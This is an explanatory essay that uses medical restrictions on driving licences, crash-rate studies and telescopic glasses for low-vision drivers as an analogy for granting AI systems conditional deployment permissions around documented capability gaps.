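# Conditional deployment permissions for AI systems with known capability gaps

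## What a conditional permission is

A conditional permission lets its holder operate only while the holder meets stated conditions. The most familiar example is a driving licence with a medical restriction. A licensing authority can allow someone who sees well by day but poorly after dark to drive in daylight only. Pilots, self-driving taxis and some medical software operate under comparable terms. Whether AI systems in general could do so is an open question. Many of them are excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others, so unrestricted permission would allow their errors, while a ban would also prevent their good work.

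### From the eye test to the licence

*Conditional licences*, by Austroads, gives daylight-only driving as its example of a licence condition for night blindness. Austroads is the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, and Australian doctors and licensing authorities work from its guidance. A doctor first examines the driver and tells the licensing authority which medical requirements for an ordinary licence the driver fails to meet. The doctor also reports how well treatment, aids or changes to the car are likely to work, proposes a monitoring plan, and may suggest restrictions. The authority then makes the decision, considering both the doctor's report and road safety.

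If the authority allows driving only in daylight, that rule is the condition. The scope of the permission is what the rule still allows, in this case driving a car by day. A compensating aid is a device, procedure or person that makes up for a weakness. Austroads lists none for night blindness, but a driver who also has blurred vision by day may have to wear prescribed lenses, and the licence then carries both conditions. The authority also sets a review date by which the driver must see a doctor again, months or years ahead depending on how the illness is likely to progress. The sanction is losing the licence, as the Queensland Government tells drivers in *How medical conditions affect your licence* that they must comply with their restrictions to keep it. In Queensland, the licence also bears the letter M, for a medical condition, and the driver must carry a current medical certificate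 and show it to any police officer who asks.

After receiving a doctor's report, a licensing authority can grant an unconditional licence, grant a conditional one, or refuse, suspend or cancel the licence. Austroads' test for a conditional licence is whether any additional road safety risk from the person's driving is acceptable. A restricted driver need not be as safe as everybody else, and Austroads puts no number on "acceptable". The authority accepts a residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the conditions in force, including the risk that they fail or that the driver ignores them. For example, someone with a daylight licence can still misjudge how long the trip home will take in winter and end up driving after dark. A conditional licence also lets the driver keep some independence, which Austroads treats as a purpose of the scheme alongside public safety. Crash records of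 restricted drivers give some idea of how well authorities balance the two.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on the stakes. For commercial drivers, an authority generally wants a medical specialist's opinion and considers each case individually, including the goods carried, the size of the vehicle and the driver's insight into the illness. Yet Austroads makes allowance for a mechanic who has to test-drive commercial vehicles, or someone who moves buses around a depot with no passengers aboard. The same impairment can therefore lead to different permissions, depending on how the vehicle is used.

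### Aids, limits and reviews

Conditions on a licence work in three ways. Some require the driver to wear or fit an aid, such as glasses, a prosthesis, or hand-operated brakes for a person who has lost the use of both legs. Others limit exposure by keeping the driver away from situations where the weakness matters. Queensland's examples include no driving beyond 10 km from home, none on roads with a speed limit above 60 km/h, and no more than two hours of driving in any 24-hour period. Review conditions require the driver to return so that a doctor can catch any decline, but don't change how the person may drive in the meantime. A single condition can also combine these types. For example, Austroads describes a condition that bars a driver with a spinal cord injury from driving when the temperature is above 25°C, unless the vehicle has air conditioning.

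An aid fails when it is too weak for the job or the driver doesn't use it. Periodic review fails when the illness worsens between reviews, which is why Austroads wants drivers whose health has worsened to tell the authority. Exposure limits depend on the driver noticing the boundary and respecting it. Under the Austroads guidance, a radius restriction suits only drivers who can understand and remember the limit, and who can cope when roadworks force them onto an unfamiliar route. People who lack insight into their impairment are usually not suitable.

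Insight is an awkward requirement for AI because a language model may not recognise when a task falls in its weak area. Such a model is much like the driver who cannot remember the boundary, so other people or other software must enforce any exposure limit on it.

### Capability gaps

A capability gap is a documented kind of task or situation in which an AI system performs worse than its use requires. Even a system that leads its field can have one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capability.

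The word "documented" also matters, because conditions can deal with weaknesses that somebody has found but offer much less protection against those nobody has looked for. A doctor can test night vision directly, but nobody can test everything that users may ask of a general-purpose model. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

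An AI system with a capability gap can still have extraordinary ability in other areas. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from a set of 50 unpublished physics research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at under three dollars a problem.

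*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. An earlier Claude model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers took each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also capped how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Human researchers would pick it an estimated 77% of the time, based on comparing the preferences with the scores of researchers outside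 the original discussion.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The range around Fable 5's 60% extends down to chance but not up to 77%. Almost all the other models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among those near chance, although both ranked with the leading models on general tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

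In *TASTE*, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time before they talked, barely above chance. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers had discussed and held with strong confidence. Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The models had no such discussion. The result is therefore good evidence against replacing a pair of researchers who confer with a model, but much weaker evidence that a model does worse than one researcher reading alone.

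Baig and colleagues also looked for causes and found that swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals came from the same question. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is tiny, but the pattern suggests that a capability gap can be narrower than it looks from the overall score, and that a condition could target that narrower gap.

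This unevenness arises partly because a program can check a formal mathematical proof, and developers can train a model on the result. Baig and colleagues point out that most attempts to automate research have been in fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering, whereas the value of much safety research depends on human opinion. Nobody yet knows how well judgement learned on checkable work transfers to other work.

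A system can be much weaker at one part of a task than at another. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, all based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The AI systems fell well short, and they had more trouble developing concrete approaches than finding the directions that a research community was working on. "Bad at research judgement" is too vague a basis for a permission's conditions, just as "bad eyesight" is too vague a basis for conditions on a driving licence.

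Correcting one gap can also open another. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot research proposals with weak methods. Under ordinary instructions, the models approved about 65% of the proposals that experts had judged unsound. Under harsher instructions, they rejected about 85% of them. But their overall score, an average over sound and unsound proposals, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many more sound ones. The harsher instruction is a compensating aid of a sort, and whether it helps depends on which mistake does more harm.

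### Weak at one thing, dangerously good at another

Developers and governments also restrict AI systems for the opposite reason: a system is dangerously good at something. The nearest equivalent on the road is a cap on a car's speed, which is unrelated to the driver's eyesight. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion Sol at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted in ptd, 2026, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). The models find and exploit software flaws more effectively than their predecessors, and the worry is what a malicious user might do with that skill.

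The distinction matters because progress has opposite effects on the two kinds of restriction. A model that gets better at judging proposals can have a condition removed, while one that gets better at breaking into computers may need more conditions. Aids are suited to restrictions that address weakness. A human reviewer can make up for a model's poor judgement, but extra help makes a capable attacker more dangerous. Medical conditions on a driving licence address weakness, as do the AI permissions that resemble them.

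One model can call for both treatments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz advises using it where the set-up makes wisdom unnecessary, or where the user knows how to draw out its intelligence. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but confining a model to work that needs no wisdom is in effect an exposure limit that users impose themselves.

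### Who can act as the licensing authority

AI has no single legal authority like the one that licenses drivers. In a field that already has a regulator, such as medical devices, that regulator can decide what an AI system may do. A state can waive a rule that would keep a system out and attach terms to the waiver, as Utah did for a system that renews prescriptions. General laws such as the EU AI Act add duties that apply across fields. Customers can also set conditions by contract. A hospital that buys an AI system can require that a member of staff check every decision before it takes effect, and it can cancel if the supplier breaks the terms.

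The developer of a general-purpose model usually decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains the company's own assessment of the models' dangerous capabilities, its threat analysis and its account of the safeguards, and OpenAI then released the models itself. For the night-blind driver, a doctor makes the finding, an authority decides and a police officer can ask to see the certificate, so the driver does none of these jobs. A developer knows its system better than any outsider does, but when it licenses that system, it does all of these jobs itself and earns money if it approves the release.

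## Drivers whose licences carry medical restrictions

Licensing authorities have restricted drivers on medical grounds for decades, and researchers can compare those decisions with crash records. In the 1960s, researchers in Washington State found that restricted drivers with diabetes or epilepsy crashed more often than other drivers, while those with heart disease crashed about as often. Several later studies followed far more people and also looked at whether crashes declined after the restrictions took effect.

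### How an assessment becomes a restriction

In Australia, Austroads lists aids for many physical impairments, such as an automatic gearbox for a disabled left leg, or a built-up seat and pedals for a very short driver. It lists none for poor attention. When a doctor reports to the licensing authority that an older driver's attention has begun to fail, the suggested conditions keep the driver out of demanding traffic by allowing only off-peak, daytime driving within a set distance of home and away from freeways. The doctor can also tell the authority what driving the patient needs to do.

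Standard conditions, such as glasses or hand controls, appear on the licence as codes. Advisory conditions, such as taking medication as prescribed, may not appear, so a police officer cannot always learn of them from the card. The formal review is separate from the patient's ordinary appointments and also checks whether the patient is following the treatment.

The distance limit is the riskiest of these conditions for a driver with failing attention. It rules out long trips and unfamiliar roads, but there are junctions and pedestrians close to home too. It also depends on the driver's memory and insight, which is why Austroads generally advises against it for people who lack them. *Older Driver Compliance With License Restrictions* (Joyce, Lococo and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports a telephone survey of older drivers in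 North Carolina. Only 43% of those with a distance limit knew they had one, compared with 65% for daylight-only driving and 70% for speed limits. One specialist who assesses impaired drivers told Joyce and colleagues that she would recommend a distance limit for someone with a cognitive impairment only if the family would help the person keep to it.

Authorities also choose conditions they can administer, even when another would fit the weakness better. American specialists sometimes recommend that a driver make no left turns, or drive for no more than 20 to 30 minutes because of poor concentration. One licensing agency could not implement the time limit, so it imposed a radius of 5 or 10 miles from home instead. Examiners in Virginia test the substitute by having the driver show that they can travel safely from home to places such as the shops or the doctor. Software can block a specific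 action each time an AI system attempts it, so an AI permission could match the capability gap more closely than a radius matches poor concentration.

### Crash rates in Saskatchewan, Utah and British Columbia

*Restricted driver licensing for medical impairments* (Marshall, Spasoff and colleagues, 2002) covered 703,758 drivers in Saskatchewan, Canada, between January 1992 and April 1999. It excluded holders of higher licence classes, who were likely to drive commercially, and people with restrictions solely for alcohol or drugs. Of the drivers studied, 23,185, or 3.3%, had a restricted licence at some point. About 87% of these had only a review condition, such as a periodic eye examination, while 3,111 had a behavioural restriction, such as driving only in daylight or within a certain distance of home.

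Saskatchewan's public insurer covers every driver, and its adjusters decide who was at fault in each crash. After adjusting for age, sex and urban or rural residence, Marshall and colleagues found that the at-fault crash rate was 13 or 14% higher for restricted drivers than for other drivers (the paper gives both figures). For drivers with behavioural restrictions, it was 18% higher. Men crashed at twice the rate of women, and the crash rate was 38% higher for city residents than for rural ones. The extra risk that Saskatchewan accepted from restricted drivers was therefore small compared with the differences by sex and residence, which no authority tries to remove.

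Marshall and colleagues then compared weekly crash rates in the four years before a restriction with those in the four years after it. At-fault crashes fell by 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.4% to 23.2%. For behavioural restrictions alone, the fall was 31.8% (17.1% to 46.5%). They estimated that restrictions had prevented up to 816 crashes. This estimate assumes that crash rates would have stayed level without the restrictions, which is the weakest point in the argument.

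Utah's figures look worse. *Evaluating Drivers Licensed with Medical Conditions in Utah, 1992-1996* (Diller, Cook and colleagues, 1999) compared each driver who had reported a medical condition with two drivers of the same sex, age group and county who had reported none. Restricted drivers with a single condition had at-fault crashes at 1.74 times the rate of their comparison drivers (interval 1.49 to 2.04). For all crashes, regardless of fault, the ratio was 1.26.

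The Utah and Saskatchewan results probably differ partly because the comparison groups were different. Utah's excluded drivers with reported medical conditions, while Saskatchewan's included anyone without a restriction, however ill. Utah's restricted drivers also generally had limits on speed, area or hours, whereas most of Saskatchewan's only had to return for examinations, so the Utah group was probably more impaired. Some of the Utah results for single conditions are based on too few crashes to use. For example, restricted drivers with musculoskeletal problems or chronic debility had 11 times the at-fault crash rate of their comparison group, but there were only two crashes among the 32 drivers.

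In British Columbia, older drivers with restricted licences had a lower risk of causing a crash than those with unrestricted ones. Nasvadi and Wister (2009), in *Do restricted drivers licenses lower crash risk among older drivers*, used insurance claims to follow all the province's drivers aged 66 and over, about 151,000 people. The most common restriction combined daylight-only driving with a maximum speed of 80 km/h. Before their restrictions, the restricted drivers had crashed more than those who stayed unrestricted. Sources disagree on how much lower the restricted drivers' risk was. The article's abstract gives it as "87% lower", but Nasvadi's 2007 thesis on the same subject, *An evaluation of crash risk among older drivers with restricted licenses*, puts it at 87% of the risk for unrestricted drivers, or 13% lower. Joyce and colleagues summarise the article as showing an 11% reduction,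 so the abstract's figure is almost certainly wrong.

### Mixed results in four American states

Joyce and colleagues obtained licensing and crash records for drivers aged 65 and over in Florida, Iowa, Maryland and Virginia. These states rarely imposed behavioural restrictions. Virginia had imposed them on 1.7% of older drivers, Iowa on 0.7%, Florida on 0.5% and Maryland on 0.05%. Daylight-only driving was the most common restriction everywhere except Maryland, which reserved it mainly for people in a low-vision programme.

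Drivers with only a daylight restriction crashed at nearly the same rate as unrestricted older drivers. Drivers with limits on speed, road type or area crashed at 2.7 times the unrestricted rate in Iowa and 3.8 times in Virginia. Joyce and colleagues also compared drivers with themselves before and after restriction, but only in three of the states, because Florida could not supply the restriction dates.

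| State and restriction | Crashes before | Crashes after | Yearly crashes per 100 drivers, before | Yearly crashes per 100 drivers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, daylight only | 13 | 13 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Iowa, speed, road or area limits | 38 | 36 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Virginia, daylight only | 659 | 389 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Virginia, speed, road or area limits | 92 | 110 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Maryland, all restrictions | 47 | 10 | 7.3 | 1.7 |

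The study gives Virginia's daylight-only drivers a crash rate of 1.2 per 100 before the restriction, but its crash counts give 2.0. With that figure corrected, the daylight restriction made almost no difference to crash rates in Iowa or Virginia. Many older drivers avoid driving in the dark anyway, so the rule may only have required what they already did.

The crash rate among drivers with speed, road or area limits fell by 23% in Iowa and rose by 14% in Virginia, but both changes could be due to chance. If crashes occur independently of one another, Iowa's 38 and 36 crashes are compatible with anything from a halving of the rate to a rise of about a fifth, and Virginia's figures with anything from a fall of 13% to a rise of 50%. Maryland's fall is too large to be due to chance alone, but it comes from 219 drivers in a state that restricted almost nobody.

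### Would crashes have fallen anyway?

Comparing restricted drivers with unrestricted ones shows how much extra risk remains while the conditions are in force, which an authority needs to know to judge whether that risk is acceptable. The comparison cannot show whether the restrictions helped or made driving worse, because the restricted drivers were more impaired to begin with. In Utah, drivers with a medical condition but no restriction had at-fault crashes at 1.49 times the rate of their comparison group, while the ratio for restricted drivers was 1.74. Diller and colleagues decided against comparing the two ratios because restricted drivers tend to be frailer and may drive very different amounts.

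Comparing drivers' crash records before and after a restriction removes the fixed differences between people, but other things change over the same period. The main concern is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 10,000 drivers each have a 5% chance of crashing in a year, and an authority restricts the 500 or so who crash. About 25 of those 500 will crash the following year even if the restrictions do nothing, so the authority will see a 95% fall in crashes among the drivers it restricted.

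Licensing authorities don't select drivers this crudely, but crashes do bring drivers to their attention. California's licensing agency searches collision reports for drivers to review, and police officers in several states refer drivers after a crash. Nasvadi found that restricted drivers in British Columbia were more likely to have caused earlier crashes. Marshall and colleagues' four-year baseline reduces the problem but cannot remove it, since one bad month counts for less over four years than over one year.

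In the Saskatchewan data, at-fault crashes fell by 0.7 per 1,000 drivers a week after the authority imposed behavioural restrictions. They also fell by about 0.2 after it imposed review conditions, which leave people free to drive as before. Perhaps doctors treated the illness, or the notice from the authority made people more careful. But some of the 0.2 may be a decline that would have happened without any condition, and the same decline could account for part of the 0.7. The reported percentages also imply that drivers with behavioural restrictions started with a higher crash rate, about 2.2 per 1,000 a week against 1.6 for all restricted drivers, so their rate had further to fall.

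Joyce and colleagues describe a Washington State evaluation that compared 449 impaired drivers who took a special examination in 1994 with matched drivers who did not. Most of the 380 who passed received limits on area or time. Their crash rate fell from 7.07 to 3.24 per 100 drivers a year, while the matched drivers' rate fell from 3.82 to 1.17. The matched drivers' rate fell more in proportion, by 69% against 54%, but the examined drivers' rate fell more in absolute terms, by 3.8 crashes per 100 drivers against 2.7. Whether the programme appears to have worked therefore depends on which scale one uses, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. In Victoria, Australia, crash rates for unrestricted drivers also fell while researchers were measuring the effect of restrictions.

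However, many of these illnesses get worse over time, so a driver's risk might have risen without the restriction. A flat crash rate, like the one for Iowa's daylight-only drivers, could therefore hide a benefit. This bias is the opposite of regression to the mean, which makes restrictions look better than they are, and none of these studies can measure either effect.

Reduced driving complicates both comparisons. Braitman, Chaudhary and McCartt (2010), in *Restricted licensing among older drivers in Iowa*, surveyed 522 drivers aged 70 and over shortly after they renewed their licences and again six months later. Those who received restrictions were already driving fewer miles than the others, and less often at night or on fast roads. Their mileage also fell more between the surveys than the others' did. Austroads' *Development and evidence base* warns of this "healthy driver" effect, in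 which people who recognise their own decline cut back or stop driving, and notes that studies often fail to control for distance driven.

None of the crash studies described here measured distance. If Saskatchewan's restricted drivers made a third fewer trips than other people, for example, their 14% excess in crashes per year would be an excess of about 70% per trip. Other road users care mostly about the yearly figure, and for them a restriction that makes somebody drive less has worked. But the driver makes fewer trips, and the restriction has not made the remaining ones any safer. The drivers may also have cut back because of their illness rather than the restriction.

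An authority could tell these explanations apart by restricting some borderline drivers at random and recording how far everyone drives. But random restriction would be hard to justify to people hit by drivers left unrestricted. Developers of AI systems can test a condition more easily, by running the same set of tasks with and without it before anyone depends on the result.

The alternative to a restriction is often no licence at all, and the evidence favours restrictions more clearly in that comparison, at least for the driver. In a small Californian survey that Joyce and colleagues summarise, 25 of the 30 people who had lost their licences had trouble getting to a grocery store. Of the ten with new restrictions, only one had trouble reaching any necessary destination, which was a doctor or hospital. A ban also does not stop everyone from driving, since some people barred by the authority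 in Utah still appeared in the crash and citation records.

### Reviews and rules since 2017

Asbridge, Desapriya and colleagues (2017) systematically reviewed seven studies in *The impact of restricted driver's licenses on crash risk for older drivers* and judged the evidence mixed but promising. Restrictions seemed most likely to help older drivers with few health conditions who needed few restrictions. Drivers in Iowa and Virginia with speed or area limits had high crash rates, which fits that pattern, although they were probably more impaired from the start.

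Newer work has added little on individual restrictions. Molnar, Eby and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Policy Approaches to Extending the Safe Mobility of Older Adults*, found that formal evaluations of licensing policies for older drivers were "quite limited". Evaluations of medical review had mostly examined the feasibility of the process and the resulting licensing decisions, and had left out crashes. *Examination of driver license renewal policies*, a 2026 study of 13 US states, linked looser renewal rules to more crashes and injuries among older drivers in urban areas, with mixed results in rural ones. It covers licence renewal, so it cannot show whether a daylight or distance limit works.

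Medical restrictions on licences remain in use despite doubts about them. NHTSA reports that 49 states and the District of Columbia can restrict the licences of older or medically at-risk drivers. Utah still relies on applicants to disclose their own health problems in a questionnaire, according to the Utah Driver License Division's *Functional Ability in Driving* (2024). In 1999, Diller and colleagues suspected that drivers in Utah's system who disliked one doctor's rating might visit others until they got a better one.

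### Do drivers keep to the conditions?

Police cannot tell by watching a car that its driver must stay within 10 miles of home, so they generally discover a violation only after stopping the driver for something else. Some officers are then reluctant to fine an older person who may simply have forgotten. Virginia had more than 13,000 older drivers with restrictions but reported only three citations among them in just over three years. Maryland reported two in six years. These counts are a poor measure of how often drivers broke their restrictions.

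Joyce and colleagues therefore looked at the circumstances of crashes. Among drivers whose only restriction was daylight driving, 3.3% of crashes in Iowa and 4.7% in Virginia happened in the dark. A few more happened at dawn or dusk, when the driver may have been minutes from home. Among drivers who also had other restrictions, 8.5% and 12.1% of crashes happened in the dark. British Columbia's figure for daylight-restricted drivers was 3.1%.

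Whether these low percentages show good compliance depends on how much older people drive at night without a restriction. In a tracking study, also by Joyce and colleagues, unrestricted older drivers made only 7.6% of their trips at night. The tracking sample was small, and trips and crashes are different measures, but much of the apparent compliance may be people driving as they would have without the restriction.

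The results for speed restrictions were less reassuring. Iowa's records included 134 crashes in which a driver with a speed restriction was on a road with a known speed limit. In 29 of them (22%), the road's limit was higher than the driver's. Almost all these drivers were restricted to 35 mph, and 21 of the 29 crashes happened on roads with limits at least 15 mph above the driver's maximum. Some restrictions cap only the driver's speed, so a person may lawfully travel slowly on a faster road. At most 22% of the 134 crashes therefore involved a violation.

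For the tracking study, Joyce and colleagues put GPS recorders and cameras in volunteers' cars in Virginia for a month. They hoped to study 40 restricted and 40 unrestricted drivers, but after sending letters to 277 restricted drivers and 600 others, they got usable data from five restricted and 17 unrestricted drivers. Three of the five had to avoid interstate highways, and the other two had to stay within 25 or 30 miles of home. The study excluded people with dementia, the group most likely to forget a limit, and people with only a daylight restriction.

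All five complied throughout the month. They averaged 56 trips, against 87 for the unrestricted drivers, and none of their trips was longer than 20 miles, so complying probably took little effort for the two with distance limits. The volunteers also knew about the recorders, although the researchers had promised not to share the data with the licensing authority. Five drivers are too few to establish a rate. Even if 45% of restricted drivers broke their conditions in a typical month, all five drivers in a random group would comply about one time in twenty.

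## Telescopic glasses for drivers and flight tests for pilots

A driver can follow a license condition that does nothing for safety. This is unlikely with ordinary glasses, because someone who can read an eye chart while wearing them will see about as well throughout the drive. Telescopic glasses are harder to judge because they sharpen the driver's sight for only a second or so at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faces a similar problem with pilots who are deaf or have lost a limb, and often has an inspector watch them fly.

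### How a bioptic telescope works

A bioptic telescope is a miniature telescope mounted in the upper part of a pair of glasses, usually for one eye. Its users have poor visual acuity (they cannot make out fine detail) from conditions such as albinism and macular disease, but their side vision is generally normal. The driver watches the road through the normal lens underneath the telescope. To examine something distant, such as a sign or the traffic ahead, the driver dips the chin to look through the telescope, then lifts the chin again.

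Drivers look through the telescope for less than 2% of their driving time, according to *Evaluation of the Driving Safety of Visually Impaired Bioptic Drivers* (Moharrer, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The rest of the time, they drive with the eyesight that failed the ordinary standard.

Magnification also hides part of the scene. The enlarged image of a small patch of road takes up much more of the retina than the patch normally would, so the ring of scenery around it disappears from that eye's view. Eye specialists call this a ring scotoma. In *Hazard Detection With Monocular Bioptic Telescopes in a Driving Simulator*, Tang, Bronstad and colleagues (2020) plotted the ring for one telescope with threefold magnification and found that it ran from about 5 to 15 degrees from the centre of view. Stronger telescopes produce larger rings. An eye with no telescope in front of it can, in principle,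 still see the area the other eye misses. Massachusetts allows drivers only a single telescope with a fixed focus and no more than threefold magnification, which limits the size of the ring and leaves the other eye free.

### What licensing authorities require

Tang and colleagues count 48 US states where bioptic telescopes are legal driving aids, but the conditions differ widely. On American eye tests, someone with 20/40 vision has to be 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 40. *Introducing a Bioptic Driving Framework* (2020), a survey of rules outside Australia by the campaign group Bioptic Drivers Australia, gives 20/40 as the usual minimum for an unrestricted American licence. Bioptic drivers typically need between 20/40 and 20/70. Some states license people with 20/200 vision, and a few accept 20/400, often with further restrictions. Some states also let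 a person drive with the telescope but not use it to pass the examination.

Bioptic licences commonly rule out night driving. Other restrictions that states place on drivers with poor sight include lower speeds, no highways and a maximum distance from home, according to Review Education Group's *Proceed with Caution*. Rules vary by state, so the same person can qualify in one state and not in the next. Wilkinson and Shahid object to this inconsistency in *Uniform Vision Standards for Driving* and note that many states, but not all, require drivers with a visual impairment to use a telescope.

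Quebec's unusually thorough programme tests both a person's eyesight through the telescope and their driving, and later rechecks both. Candidates must have a stable eye condition, at least 20/200 vision in the better eye, and 20/50 vision through a telescope that magnifies no more than four times. They then train for four months on a simulator and twelve months in a car before taking the province's driving test. Those who pass must submit an eye report every year and be re-evaluated every two years.

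### The La Trobe review

When drivers and learners in the Australian state of Victoria asked to use bioptic telescopes, the state's Department of Transport and Planning commissioned La Trobe University to study the safety implications. In *Driving with Bioptic Telescopes*, Stuckey, Vukicevic and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 published articles and then analysed 19 driving tasks themselves.

Stuckey and colleagues judged the published research to be generally poor. Most of it came from eye specialists, who had measured acuity carefully but paid little attention to abilities more closely linked to crashes, such as perceiving motion and coping with glare. No study had examined how a telescope's effect varies with the road and the traffic. They found evidence that telescopes improve users' mobility and quality of life, but no evidence that telescopes are likely to maintain or improve road safety.

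The second part was a cognitive walkthrough. The researchers chose real locations in Victoria, from rural highways to busy suburban streets, and worked through what a driver has to notice, judge and do in each. Then they added the demands of using a telescope and estimated whether a driver could manage it, what might go wrong and what the driver would gain.

One task was overtaking a slow truck on a two-lane road with a 100 km/h limit. A driver could use the telescope to check for oncoming traffic before pulling out, which the researchers counted as a potential benefit. But the magnified view would probably not help the driver judge an oncoming car's distance or speed, which is what makes overtaking difficult. Once the driver had pulled out, they would have no attention to spare for the telescope.

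A look through the telescope takes a median of 1.4 seconds, considerably longer than a glance in the mirror. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 39 metres in that time. The driver is concentrating on a narrow view, and a hazard may appear in the blind ring. Stuckey and colleagues thought drivers would be unlikely to use the telescope in several of the 19 tasks, because they would be too busy or have no reason to think they needed it. Most danger comes from things drivers notice late or never notice, and drivers can't deliberately aim the telescope at a hazard until they have noticed it.

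Users often say that the telescopes let them read signs from farther away. Stuckey and colleagues replied that drivers can recognise Stop and Give Way signs by their distinctive shapes and colours, even without sharp sight, and that spoken directions from a navigation app are usually safer than reading direction signs. They concluded that the added risk probably outweighs any safety benefit. *Bioptic Telescopes & Fitness to Drive*, a later article for eye-care professionals by Vukicevic, Stuckey and colleagues, accepted that a driver could safely use a telescope at low speeds in predictable surroundings, for example to read a distant sign on a quiet country road.

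Victoria's licensing agency, VicRoads, then adopted a policy against bioptic telescopes in licence applications and announced it in a December 2025 letter. An advocate's blog, *Australian bioptic driving history and current status* (2026), describes the letter and attacks the research behind the decision, mainly because the La Trobe team did not observe any trained bioptic drivers. This is a serious weakness, because a walkthrough can identify ways an aid might cause a crash but cannot measure how often they occur, and experienced users may be good at choosing a safe moment to look. Stuckey and colleagues called for research on bioptic drivers in everyday traffic, but thought Australia had too few of them to attempt it. Their finding that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit is therefore much better supported than their conclusion that telescopes add risk overall.

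Australia's national guidance on telescopic glasses for drivers has changed repeatedly. In 2012, it recommended that an eye specialist with experience of the devices assess each driver individually. The 2016 edition rejected telescopes as a way to meet the standard, and ministers restored the earlier wording in 2017. Since 2022, the guidance has let an authority refuse a licence to anyone who cannot meet the acuity standard without the telescope. The guidance is under review again, and the National Transport Commission's *Assessing Fitness to Drive Review* schedules a 2027 public consultation on draft revisions.

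### How safely do bioptic drivers drive?

The best evidence on the other side comes from observing bioptic drivers on the road. *Characteristics of On-Road Driving Performance of Persons With Central Vision Loss* (Wood, McGwin and colleagues, 2013) compared 23 licensed bioptic drivers with 23 people of similar age with normal sight on 14.6 miles of city streets, suburbs and highways. Two evaluators in the back seat scored each driver independently. They rated 22 of the 23 bioptic drivers and all the drivers with normal sight as safe. The groups did equally well at detecting pedestrians and judging gaps in traffic. Bioptic drivers steered less steadily, braked suddenly more often, and recognised fewer signs and traffic signals.

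A state programme had already selected these drivers for bioptic licences, so the study cannot show how well the average applicant would drive. The sample is also small, so one failure among 23 drivers is statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in five.

Moharrer and colleagues recorded ordinary driving with cameras in the cars of 20 bioptic drivers and 19 drivers with normal or nearly normal sight. Nobody crashed, but the bioptic drivers had eight near-collisions in 292 hours, or one every 37 hours, and the comparison drivers had four in 169 hours, or one every 42 hours. After adjustment for age and sex, the estimated risk for bioptic drivers was nearly twice as high, though with so few events the difference could easily have been due to chance. The study is therefore too small to establish that bioptic drivers are as safe as others. The researchers calculated that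 confirming a doubling of the risk would take about 49 drivers in each group and six months of recording. The comparison drivers were also about 20 years older, and they committed more minor faults, such as failing to stop completely at junctions.

Crash records go back further, but their results conflict. Bioptic Drivers Australia lists older studies in which bioptic drivers crashed at 1.9 times the general rate in California, 1.34 times in Texas and 1.2 times in Illinois. The Californian figure has long influenced Australian licensing decisions, although the group it describes included people with very different levels of eyesight and nobody knows how many were wearing their telescopes when they crashed. California continued to license bioptic drivers. Moharrer and colleagues report that past studies comparing bioptic drivers with normally sighted ones have found lower, similar, higher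 and mixed collision rates.

Experience seems to affect bioptic drivers' crash rates more than eyesight does. Bradley Dougherty, an optometry researcher at Ohio State University, and his colleagues studied the crash records of 237 bioptic drivers. Those who had once held an ordinary licence had 0.077 collisions a year, while those who had learned to drive with the telescope had 0.20. Dougherty told Healio (2015) that the novices' crash rate fell significantly as they gained experience, much as it does for new drivers with normal sight.

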